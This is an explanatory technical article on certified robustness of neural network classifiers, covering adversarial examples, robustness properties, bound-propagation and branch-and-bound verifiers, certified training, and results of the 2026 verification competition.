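# Certified Robustness of Machine Learning Models and How It Differs from Testing and Explanation

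## Background: classifiers, adversarial examples and properties that can be proved

Certified robustness is the study of proofs about how a machine learning model responds to changes in its input. A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated set can alter the model's decision. For example, it might prove that an image classifier will return the same answer after any adjustment of an image's pixels by less than a given amount. The subject grew out of the discovery, in the early 2010s, that classifiers with high accuracy on ordinary data fail on inputs that someone has deliberately made small changes to. Testing can find such failures but cannot rule them out, because even a small image can be altered in far more ways than anyone could try. A proof can rule them out, provided that someone first states exactly what it should establish.

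### Classifiers, scores and margins

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) defines as graphs of simple operations on numbers. Two kinds of operation are enough to build a useful network. A weighted sum multiplies each input by a constant, called its weight, and adds the results, often along with another constant. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network alternates layers of weighted sums with layers of ReLUs. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on labelled examples. The weights then stay fixed, so the network is an ordinary mathematical function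 and one can prove theorems about it.

The last layer produces a numerical score for each class, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. Many networks also convert the scores into probabilities, which leaves their order unchanged. The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score of any other class. When the input changes, the margin is still computed for the class chosen at the original input, and the decision stays the same as long as that margin is above zero.

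A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B, is small enough to check by hand:

score of A = 1 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

score of B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

m(x) = 1 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Here m is the margin of A over B, and the network returns A if m is positive and B otherwise. The two ReLU units come from the first layer of a worked example in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023). At the input (1, 0), both sums equal 1, so A scores 2 and B scores 1. The margin is 1, and the network returns A. At (0, −2), the first sum is −2, which the ReLU changes to 0, and the second is 2. A then scores 1 and B scores 2, so the margin is −1 and the network returns B.

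Reducing the decision to the sign of one number is standard. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) describes the general version, which adds a final layer so that the network has a single output that is positive exactly when the requirement holds.

### Measuring the size of a change

A claim about small changes to an input must specify how the size of a change is measured. The literature mostly uses two distances. The ℓ₂ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each input. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single input. Moving from (1, 0) to (1.3, −0.4) changes the inputs by 0.3 and 0.4, so the ℓ₂ distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4. This move reduces the toy network's margin from 1 to 0.2, and the decision remains A.

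In two dimensions, the points within a given ℓ₂ distance fill a disc, and those within a given ℓ∞ distance fill a square. With many inputs, the two distances can differ greatly. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and every pixel shifts by 0.1, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1, but the ℓ₂ distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. A radius is therefore meaningful only when the distance is specified. Neither distance closely matches human perception, and both are popular largely because they are easy to calculate with.

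### Adversarial examples

In work first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, treated the deception of a classifier as an optimisation problem. Earlier attacks of this kind had covered only linear classifiers and a limited family of others. The new method covered any classifier whose score has a slope that a computer can calculate. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and looks for the input x that

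minimises g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where g is the classifier's score for "malicious" and d is a distance. The search repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the score falls fastest, and returns to the edge of the allowed region whenever it strays outside.

With this method the group altered a handwritten "3" so that a linear classifier classified it as a "7", although the picture barely resembled one. They then attacked classifiers that detected malware in PDF files from keyword counts. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, and five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear classifier. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but only because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, so the search had no slope to follow and stopped early. Once the group added a term that drew the search towards known legitimate files,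 it succeeded against neural networks as well.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found the same weakness in deep networks for images. They coined the term *adversarial example* for an input altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. They searched for the smallest change, in ℓ₂ distance, that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, they produced images that looked the same as the originals to a person but that the network always labelled "ostrich".

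They also compared these changes with random noise, which did far less damage. For a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.065 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the images. With noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable, the network still classified 51% of the images correctly.

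A single weighted sum shows how this can happen. Suppose the sum runs over 784 pixels with weights of +1 or −1, and an attacker may change each pixel by 0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight and lower the rest, which moves the sum by 7.84. If the attacker chooses the directions at random, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.28, or 1/28 as much. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial examples. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' nonlinearity and overfitting.

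How often random noise of a given size flips a classifier's decision reveals little about whether any change of that size can flip it, which is the concern with adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image will rarely hit. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that such changes are easy to compute but rarely arise by chance. Research has divided along the same line, and *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) associates verification with deliberate attacks, and testing with random corruptions such as noise.

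A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, wants and can change. Biggio and colleagues compared an attacker who knew the whole classifier with one who knew only its type and the features it used. The second attacker trained a substitute on 100 sample files, labelled by querying the real classifier, and attacked the substitute. The resulting files evaded the real classifier almost as often as the first attacker's did. Partly for this reason, work on certificates usually assumes the stronger attacker. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li (2020), takes as standard an attacker who has every weight of the model and can move the input anywhere within a distance ε of the original. The altered inputs that a claim covers make up its perturbation set.

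### Properties: preconditions and postconditions

To prove something about a network, one must state it as a property, also known as a specification: a sentence of the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this condition". The part that describes the inputs is the precondition, and the part that describes the output is the postcondition. Albarghouthi writes the two around a call to the network f:

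{ precondition } r ← f(x) { postcondition }

A property holds if, for every input x that satisfies the precondition, the output r satisfies the postcondition. A counterexample is an input that satisfies the precondition but not the postcondition, and a single one refutes the property. For the function that adds 1 to its input, the property "if x ≤ 0.1 then r ≤ 1" fails because x = 0.1 gives r = 1.1.

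Quite different aims fit this form. In the table below, c is a given image and S is a chosen set of its pixels.

| Property | Precondition on the input x | Postcondition on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Every pixel lies within 0.1 of its value in c | The class is the same as for c |
| Sufficient explanation | The pixels in S keep their values in c; every other pixel lies within 0.1 of its value in c | The class is the same as for c |
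| Aircraft collision-avoidance rule | The other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less; one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more | The score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 |

A sufficient explanation differs from local robustness only in its precondition, which fixes a subset S of the pixels. If the property is true, the pixels in S are enough to guarantee the decision.

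The collision-avoidance rule comes from Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*. They studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which 45 small networks replaced a two-gigabyte table of advice. Each network scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the lowest score wins. The rule limits how high "clear of conflict" can score when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient for neural networks, whose inputs vary continuously, so faulty behaviour can occur between any two simulated cases. Their program proved the rule for 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other four. On a different rule it found a counterexample, an input where a network contradicted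 the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

These rules are still a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) defines each task in the annual competition for verification programs as a network, a property and a time limit. There are 186 collision-avoidance tasks, each with a limit of 116 seconds, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days.

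Competing verification programs need a common language for stating properties. These programs often treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers, but computers run the network with rounded ones. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the first version of the shared language gave users no way to state which they meant. The new version requires a number type for every input and output. Without one, a proof about the exact function could be mistaken for a proof about the program the computer runs.

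The larger obstacle is that many things people want from a classifier have no formal statement. "This network recognises faces correctly" would need a precondition that picks out, from all possible arrays of pixels, those that show a given person, and nobody can write that condition down. Albarghouthi makes the same point about recognising cats and translating Hindi, tasks for which people use machine learning because they lack a mathematical definition. To state that a car's vision system has detected every pedestrian, one must know from the pixels alone whether there are pedestrians and where, and *CAMUS* (2019) observes that a faultless way of extracting this would already have solved the original problem. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing systems with machine learning components, calls formal specification of perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

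Some methods partly avoid this problem. *VERIFAI* specifies the behaviour of the whole system, such as the car, instead of its vision component. *CAMUS* proposes generating the images with a simulator, where the position of each pedestrian is known, but the resulting property then holds only for pedestrians as the simulator draws them. Local robustness avoids the problem more simply. Its postcondition refers to the network's own decision on a reference image, so it doesn't require a definition of a face or a cat. However, it concerns only stability. As Brau and colleagues stress, a network can be provably stable around an input it gets wrong, and it will then be wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

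### Local robustness, radii and certificates

Local robustness at an input x₀, for a radius ε, is the property that every input within distance ε of x₀ receives the same decision as x₀. Li and colleagues restate it as a minimisation problem: find the smallest margin that the class in question has anywhere in the perturbation set. If that minimum is above zero, the property holds. (They and several other authors use the true class of x₀ here instead of the class the network chose, which builds correctness at x₀ into the definition.)

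Local robustness is a property of a single input, so proving it at one input does not prove it at another. Katz and colleagues checked five inputs to one of the collision-avoidance networks, using ℓ∞ distance. For two of them, they proved robustness at 0.025 but found a counterexample within 0.05. For the other three, they proved robustness up to 0.1.

Katz and colleagues define a network as globally robust if, for any two inputs within δ of each other, each class score differs by at most a set tolerance. They use scores because no classifier that returns more than one class can always give nearby inputs the same class. Inputs just either side of a class boundary receive different classes however close together they are. Checking global robustness requires running two copies of the network side by side and searching the entire input space, which Katz and colleagues managed only for small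 networks.

The robust radius of an input is the distance from it to the nearest input with a different decision. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the same quantity the maximal safe radius. For the toy network at (1, 0), the robust radius is 0.5 in both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ distance. It is at most 0.5 because at (1, −0.5) the two sums are 0.5 and 1.5, so m = 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0 and the decision is B. Showing that no closer input receives class B requires a proof, because there are infinitely many closer inputs.

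A certified radius is a distance proved to be no larger than the robust radius. If a method proves that every input within 0.3 of (1, 0) receives class A, then 0.3 is a certified radius, even though the robust radius at that point is larger. The certificate is the proved statement that local robustness holds at this input for this perturbation set. Usage varies, and Brau and colleagues use "certificate" to mean the radius.

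A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a given network. It is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Each requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound and one that answers "proved" to everything always reaches an answer. Many practical verifiers, including most of those that work by bounding a network's outputs, are sound but not complete. When such a verifier fails to prove local robustness at 0.4, the network may be vulnerable at that distance, or the method may be too crude to show that it is safe. Some methods also relax soundness, allowing a false certificate with a small, controlled probability such as 0.1%.

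Soundness is a theorem about an algorithm, and the program that implements the algorithm can still contain bugs. The competition organisers therefore give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. One of their benchmarks consists of artificial tasks, some with counterexamples that its designers hid where standard attacks have trouble finding them. If a verifier reports that it has proved a property with a hidden counterexample, the organisers know the result is wrong.

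Each certificate covers a single input, so summarizing a whole model requires a test set. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate holds at a stated radius. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and a verifier certifies 600 of those 900 at radius 0.5, the certified accuracy at that radius is 60%. If the verifier is sound, the model is both correct and robust at that radius on at least 60% of the test images. The true share may well be higher, because some of the other 300 correctly classified images may be robust even though the verifier could not prove it.

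## Proving robustness by bounding a network's outputs

A network is locally robust at an input if the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set is above zero. Computing that minimum exactly can take impractically long, so most verifiers compute a provable lower bound on it instead. A positive lower bound proves robustness, while a zero or negative one is inconclusive. Verifiers differ in how close their bounds come to the true minimum and in how much computation they use.

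### Interval bounds

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, or IBP. Working from input to output, it replaces every number in the network with an interval that contains all the values the number can take. To add two intervals, the verifier adds their lower ends together and their upper ends together. The smallest possible value of a difference is the lower end of the first interval minus the upper end of the second. The verifier applies a ReLU to each end separately.

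The toy network has the margin m = 1 + ReLU(s) − ReLU(t), where s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂. Around the input (1, 0), with changes of up to ε = 0.2 in ℓ∞ distance, the calculation is:

x₁ lies in [0.8, 1.2] and x₂ lies in [−0.2, 0.2]

s and t both lie in [0.6, 1.4], and so do ReLU(s) and ReLU(t)

m ≥ 1 + 0.6 − 1.4 = 0.2

The margin is positive throughout the square, so a few additions have proved a statement about infinitely many inputs.

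At ε = 0.4, s and t both lie in [0.2, 1.8], and the bound is 1 + 0.2 − 1.8 = −0.6. Because the bound is negative, it doesn't settle whether the network is robust at this radius. The calculation combines the smallest s with the largest t, but no single input produces both, since s is 0.2 only if x₁ = 0.6 and t is 1.8 only if x₁ = 1.4. Intervals record the range of each number but not how the numbers depend on each other. For any ε up to 0.5, the interval bound on this network is 1 − 4ε, whereas the true minimum is 1 − 2ε. Intervals therefore certify only radii below 0.25, half the robust radius of 0.5.

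The error in interval bounds compounds from layer to layer. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of methods for training verifiable networks, cites results showing that this error grows exponentially with a network's depth. The advantage of intervals is that computing them takes about as much work as running the network twice.

### Linear bounds

A verifier can preserve the dependence between numbers by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input instead of with constants. CROWN, a method from 2018, does this, and several of the strongest current verifiers build on it. A weighted sum of linear functions is itself linear, so only the ReLUs need approximation. Suppose the verifier has already established that the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u. There are three cases:

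| State of the ReLU | Condition | What the verifier uses |
|---|---|---|
| Active | l ≥ 0 | ReLU(z) = z |
| Inactive | u ≤ 0 | ReLU(z) = 0 |
| Undecided | l < 0 < u | αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1 |

The linear bounds are exact for ReLUs that are always active or always inactive. An undecided ReLU has an input with a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. Its upper line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u), and its lower line passes through the origin with slope α. The values l and u can be computed with interval arithmetic or, more tightly, by applying the linear method to each hidden layer in turn.

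The verifier then works backwards from the margin, replacing each ReLU with its lower line where the ReLU adds to the margin and with its upper line where it subtracts from it. After the last substitution, the verifier has a linear function of the input that is a lower bound on the margin throughout the perturbation set. For changes of up to ε in ℓ∞ distance, the function's minimum is its value at the original input minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients.

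At ε = 0.4, the ranges of s and t are both [0.2, 1.8]. Both ReLUs are active, so the substitution is exact:

m = 1 + (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 1 + 2x₂

The input x₁, which loosened the interval bound, cancels out. The smallest value is 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2, so the decision is certified at ε = 0.4. The same argument works for every ε below 0.5, so linear bounds certify this network's decision at every radius up to the robust radius.

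At ε = 0.6, s and t range over [−0.2, 2.2], so each ReLU could be active or inactive. With a lower slope of 1, the linear bound is −0.3, which neither proves nor refutes the property. Verifiers therefore usually also search for a counterexample, with the same kind of downhill search that Biggio and colleagues used to attack classifiers. From (1, 0), the margin falls fastest as x₂ decreases, and the search ends at (1, −0.6). This input refutes the property, because s = 0.4 and t = 1.6 there, so m = 1 + 0.4 − 1.6 = −0.2.

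Linear bounds are more accurate than interval bounds but take more computation. For a network with L layers of w units, Li and colleagues put the computation at the order of Lw² for interval bounds and Lw³ for linear bounds. Semidefinite programming gives even tighter bounds but requires heavier optimisation.

A proof from any sound verifier is enough, so one can try several in turn. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) first ran a fast verifier based on linear programming, then ran a semidefinite one only on the inputs the first did not certify. On a small network for handwritten digits, the linear verifier certified 14% of the inputs. The semidefinite one alone certified 22% in 156 minutes, and the combination certified 36% in 72 minutes. In theory the semidefinite verifier should have certified every input that the linear one did, but its calculation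 failed to converge on some inputs.

### Branch and bound

On some networks, no choice of lines is good enough. Take a single input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

m = 0.25 + p − q, where p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x)

If p and q are separate neurons, a verifier bounds each one on its own, even though they always have the same value. The true margin is 0.25 everywhere. Intervals put p and q in [0, 1] and give a bound of 0.25 + 0 − 1 = −0.75. Linear bounds give

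m ≥ 0.25 + αx − (x + 1)/2 = −0.25 + (α − ½)x

The minimum of the right-hand side is −0.25 when α = ½ and −0.75 when α is 0 or 1. No slope raises the minimum above −0.25, and neither does a linear program that uses the lower lines for slopes 0 and 1 together, because at x = 0 the lines still allow p = 0 and q = ½.

Splitting the problem on the sign of x solves it. If x ≥ 0, both ReLUs are active and m = 0.25 + x − x = 0.25. If x ≤ 0, both are inactive and m = 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25. The two cases cover every input, so the margin is at least 0.25 everywhere.

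Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin for the whole problem and, if the bound is not positive, splits the problem in two. It then bounds each part, discards those with a positive bound, and splits the others again. The process ends when no part remains, which proves the property, or when the verifier finds an actual input with a negative margin, which refutes it. Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the network linear on the corresponding part of the input space, so a verifier that can split down to this level and solve the resulting linear problems is complete.

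With n undecided ReLUs there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is more than a million for n = 20. Branch and bound is practical because one good bound can prove robustness for a huge group of combinations at once. A verifier can also split the range of an input instead of a ReLU's state. PyRAT, a verifier developed by the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, according to its developers' description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. Splitting inputs works well for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, but for an image with thousands of pixels, halving the range of one pixel usually changes the bounds very little.

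### How α,β-CROWN tightens its bounds

α,β-CROWN, whose development team is based at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The two Greek letters stand for two sets of numbers that the program adjusts to improve its bounds.

The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can search for the slopes that give the best one. In the example with p and q, the bound as a function of the slope is −0.25 − |α − ½|. Starting from α = 1, the program calculates that the bound rises as α falls, so it lowers α in steps until it reaches ½, which improves the bound from −0.75 to −0.25. In a real network, the program adjusts the slopes of all undecided ReLUs together, including the slopes used to compute the ranges l and u of the hidden layers. If it stops early, the bound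 is weaker but still valid.

The β values bring in what a split implies. Suppose that, instead of splitting on x, the program splits p and q separately, which makes four cases. In the case where p is active and q is inactive, p = x and q = 0, so m = 0.25 + x. Over the whole range from −1 to 1, the smallest value is −0.75, at x = −1. But p is active only if x ≥ 0, so x = −1 does not belong to this case. The program enforces the condition by subtracting βx, where β is zero or positive. Since x ≥ 0, the subtraction can only lower the function, and the result is still a valid lower bound:

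m ≥ 0.25 + x − βx

With β = 1 the right-hand side is 0.25 for every x, which completes this case. The opposite mixed case works the same way, with the condition x ≤ 0. In the two cases where p and q are in the same state, m is 0.25 without any correction. β is a Lagrange multiplier, and the program finds good values for it with the same stepwise search it uses for α.

This technique avoids solving a separate linear program for every case. Each case requires only another round of bound propagation, which a graphics processor can run for many cases at once. For hard problems, α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that relate several neurons and exclude impossible combinations, and for smaller networks it can call an exact solver.

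### Exact solvers and the cost of completeness

Exact solvers start from a description of the network with no approximation in it. One common form is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables may take only whole values. For each undecided ReLU with input z between l and u and output y, the encoding adds a variable d that must be 0 or 1, along with four inequalities:

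y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·d,  y ≤ z − l(1 − d)

If d = 1, the inequalities force y = z and z ≥ 0, which is the active state. If d = 0, they force y = 0 and z ≤ 0, which is the inactive state. A general-purpose solver can then look for the smallest margin. If d could take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities would allow exactly the region between the upper line of the undecided case and the ReLU itself. Dropping the requirement that d be a whole number therefore turns the exact problem into the linear approximation.

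Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers also give exact answers, but they do so by combining a search through logical cases with a procedure that checks the arithmetic of each case. Katz and colleagues used this approach in the program that proved the collision-avoidance rules. It adapts the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and splits a ReLU into its two states only when necessary.

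All complete methods take exponential time in the worst case, and a theorem by Katz and colleagues explains why a better algorithm is unlikely. They proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. The proof turns logical formulas into networks. Consider the clause "a or not b or c", in which each variable is 0 for false or 1 for true. The expression

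1 − ReLU(b − a − c)

equals 0 for a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, the only combination that makes the clause false, and equals 1 for the other seven. A network can check all the clauses of a long formula this way, and further ReLUs can detect inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would then quickly decide whether any such formula can be true, and with it every other problem in the large class called NP. Nobody knows a method that does this, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

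The same barrier limits approximate methods. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no verifier whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction, say a tenth, of the radius that a complete verifier would certify. Both results concern the worst case. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 networks that encode random formulas with up to 100 variables. Neither theorem rules out fast verification of a particular network, so it is worthwhile to train networks for that purpose.

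### Training networks that a verifier can handle

A network's weights, as well as the function it computes, affect how hard it is to verify. Near (1, 0), the toy network's margin is 1 + 2x₂. A network with a single unit and the margin ReLU(1 + 2x₂) computes the same function there, but at ε = 0.4 interval bounds give its exact minimum margin, 0.2, instead of the toy network's lower bound of −0.6. Certified training looks for weights like the second network's.

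Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the scores favour the wrong class. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin of the correct class. Robust training aims to reduce the worst loss anywhere in the perturbation set. This is as hard to compute as the smallest margin, so training methods approximate it in one of two ways. Adversarial training searches for an input with a high loss by running an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), the step-by-step search described above. The loss it finds is never higher than the worst loss. IBP training calculates the loss from the interval bound on the margin, which gives a value that is never lower than the worst loss. On the toy network at ε = 0.4, the attack finds a margin of 0.2, which gives a loss of 0.60, and the interval bound of −0.6 gives a loss of 1.04.

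Adversarial training alone produces networks that resist attacks but that verifiers cannot handle. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tested five such networks, allowing the verifier 1,000 seconds for each input. In each case it failed to verify any of the first ten. IBP training produces verifiable networks at a high cost in accuracy, and two newer methods reduce that cost by moving part of the way towards adversarial training:

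- SABR uses an attack to find a bad input and then applies interval bounds only to a small box near it, inside the perturbation set. If the box on the toy network has half the original radius, it covers x₁ from 0.8 to 1.2 and x₂ from −0.4 to 0. The interval bound there is 1 + 0.4 − 1.6 = −0.2, which lies between the full interval bound of −0.6 and the true minimum of 0.2.
- MTL-IBP calculates both losses and minimises (1 − τ) × (attack loss) + τ × (interval loss), where τ is a weight between 0 and 1.

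Either loss can be lower than the worst-case loss, so a low loss during training doesn't prove that the network is robust. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the network after training.

Certified training makes verification easier partly because it makes the interval bounds more accurate. Mao and colleagues measure this with propagation tightness, which is roughly the width of the best possible bounds divided by the width of the interval bounds. For the toy network at ε = 0.4, the margin ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 and the interval from −0.6 to 2.6, so the tightness is 1.6/3.2 = 0.5. For the single-unit version it is 1. Certified training also reduces the number of undecided ReLUs, so branch and bound has fewer cases to check. Mao and colleagues estimated that number for networks trained on handwritten digits at ε = 0.1 by sampling 50 inputs around each image. An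 IBP-trained network had about a third as many undecided ReLUs as one trained with a strong adversarial method.

The same pressure lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The toy network is robust at ε = 0.4, but its interval loss is the same as for a network that is not, so IBP training would change its weights unnecessarily. Training often does this by switching neurons off. An inactive ReLU outputs 0 for the whole perturbation set, so it adds no width to the intervals, but it also contributes nothing to the classification. Mao and colleagues trained networks of the same design with each method and measured ordinary accuracy, in percent. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes. All radii are ℓ∞ distances.

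| Data and radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (PGD) | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 | 98.87 | 99.08 | 99.18 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 | 98.54 | 98.66 | 98.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 | 67.49 | 77.86 | 78.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 | 48.51 | 52.71 | 54.28 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 | 26.77 | 30.58 | 35.97 |

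In the table, adversarial training loses 12.6 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 because the network must resist attacks. MTL-IBP loses another 24.4 points, mostly because the network must also be verifiable. On handwritten digits both losses are small. Melis and colleagues recently improved certified accuracy slightly by training each network to imitate one that is robust to attacks, but at 8/255 their network was still almost 20 points less accurate than the one it imitated.

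Training with linear bounds has consistently worked worse than training with intervals, even though linear bounds are more accurate. Melis and colleagues, like earlier researchers, argue that this happens because tighter bounds make the loss change abruptly as the network's weights change, so adjusting the weights gradually fails. Recent methods therefore keep intervals but give the interval loss a small weight. When Melis and colleagues reduced this weight from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, ordinary accuracy rose throughout, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

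### Uneven comparisons between training methods

Much of the published progress in certified training came from unfair comparisons. Mao and colleagues observed that researchers often copied the results of older methods from earlier papers, although the training schedules, the verifiers and the time allowed for verification had all changed. Researchers had also spent little effort tuning the older methods. Some implementations also contained errors in batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values using statistics of the current batch of training images, and these errors could be found only by reading the code.

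Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library, with the same network design and verifier, and tuned each method separately. Almost every method then did better than originally published, and the oldest often improved most. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the published share of test images uncertified or misclassified was 6.90% for IBP and 6.38% for the best newer methods, so IBP's error was 8.15% larger. After tuning, the shares were 6.20% and 6.05%, a relative difference of 2.48%.

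Newer methods still had a clear advantage at small radii. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was more than eight points higher than IBP's at 2/255, but the two were almost equal at 8/255. Mao and colleagues relate this to how strongly each method constrains the weights. At small radii, the networks with the loosest intervals consistently had the highest certified accuracy. At large radii this pattern no longer held, and loosening the constraint carelessly could do harm.

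### The 2026 verification competition

The annual verification competition is the main public comparison of complete verifiers. It ranked 13 tools in 2026, up from seven in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with settings that each team chooses. The time limit varies by task, and all proofs finished within it score the same, however long they took. Participants vote on the benchmarks. In 2026, the regular track had 3,373 tasks from the 24 benchmarks that at least half of the participants supported, and an extended track had 245 tasks from six others.

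Proofs and counterexamples count equally towards a tool's points, and wrong answers carry the heavy penalty already described. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, which stops a benchmark with 1,000 tasks from outweighing one with 12. The maximum score in the regular track was therefore 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the top five:

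| Tool | Score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. Vibecheck was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. (Bak is also one of the competition's organisers.) It combines established techniques, including interval and linear bounds, optimised slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its creators describe as possibly new. It finished well ahead of tools that research groups had developed over several years, came second in the extended track as well, and had no wrong answers in the regular track.

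SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry by Konstantin Kaulen, helps to measure what branch and bound contributes because it never splits a problem. It runs an attack, tries linear bounds with optimised slopes, and stops if neither gives an answer. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On a benchmark of malware classifiers it solved 149 of 150 tasks, almost as many as the winner. On a benchmark of image classifiers with 100 classes it proved none, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. This contrast arises partly because the designers of the image benchmark had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify.

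The networks varied enormously in size, but size was a poor guide to difficulty. The table gives a selection:

| Benchmark | Network | Weights | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | Fully connected | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
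| TinyImageNet | Convolutional, with residual connections | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 | 178 of 200 |
| ImageNet (VGG-16) | Convolutional | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | Transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 111 of 200 |

The difficulty of a proof depends more on the number of undecided ReLUs and the number of inputs that can change than on the number of weights. For the network with 138 million weights, the properties to be proved ranged from changes to all of the image's values to changes to a single pixel, and a proof about one pixel leaves few ReLUs undecided. A benchmark of image generators included networks with up to 68 million weights, but only five inputs could vary.

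Certified training does not remove the difficulty either. Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 ended without an answer. Widening the CIFAR-10 network for radius 2/255 raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but it also raised the share of unanswered runs from 6.6% to 14.3% and lowered certified accuracy. The competition used 60 of these tasks, deliberately including many hard ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them.

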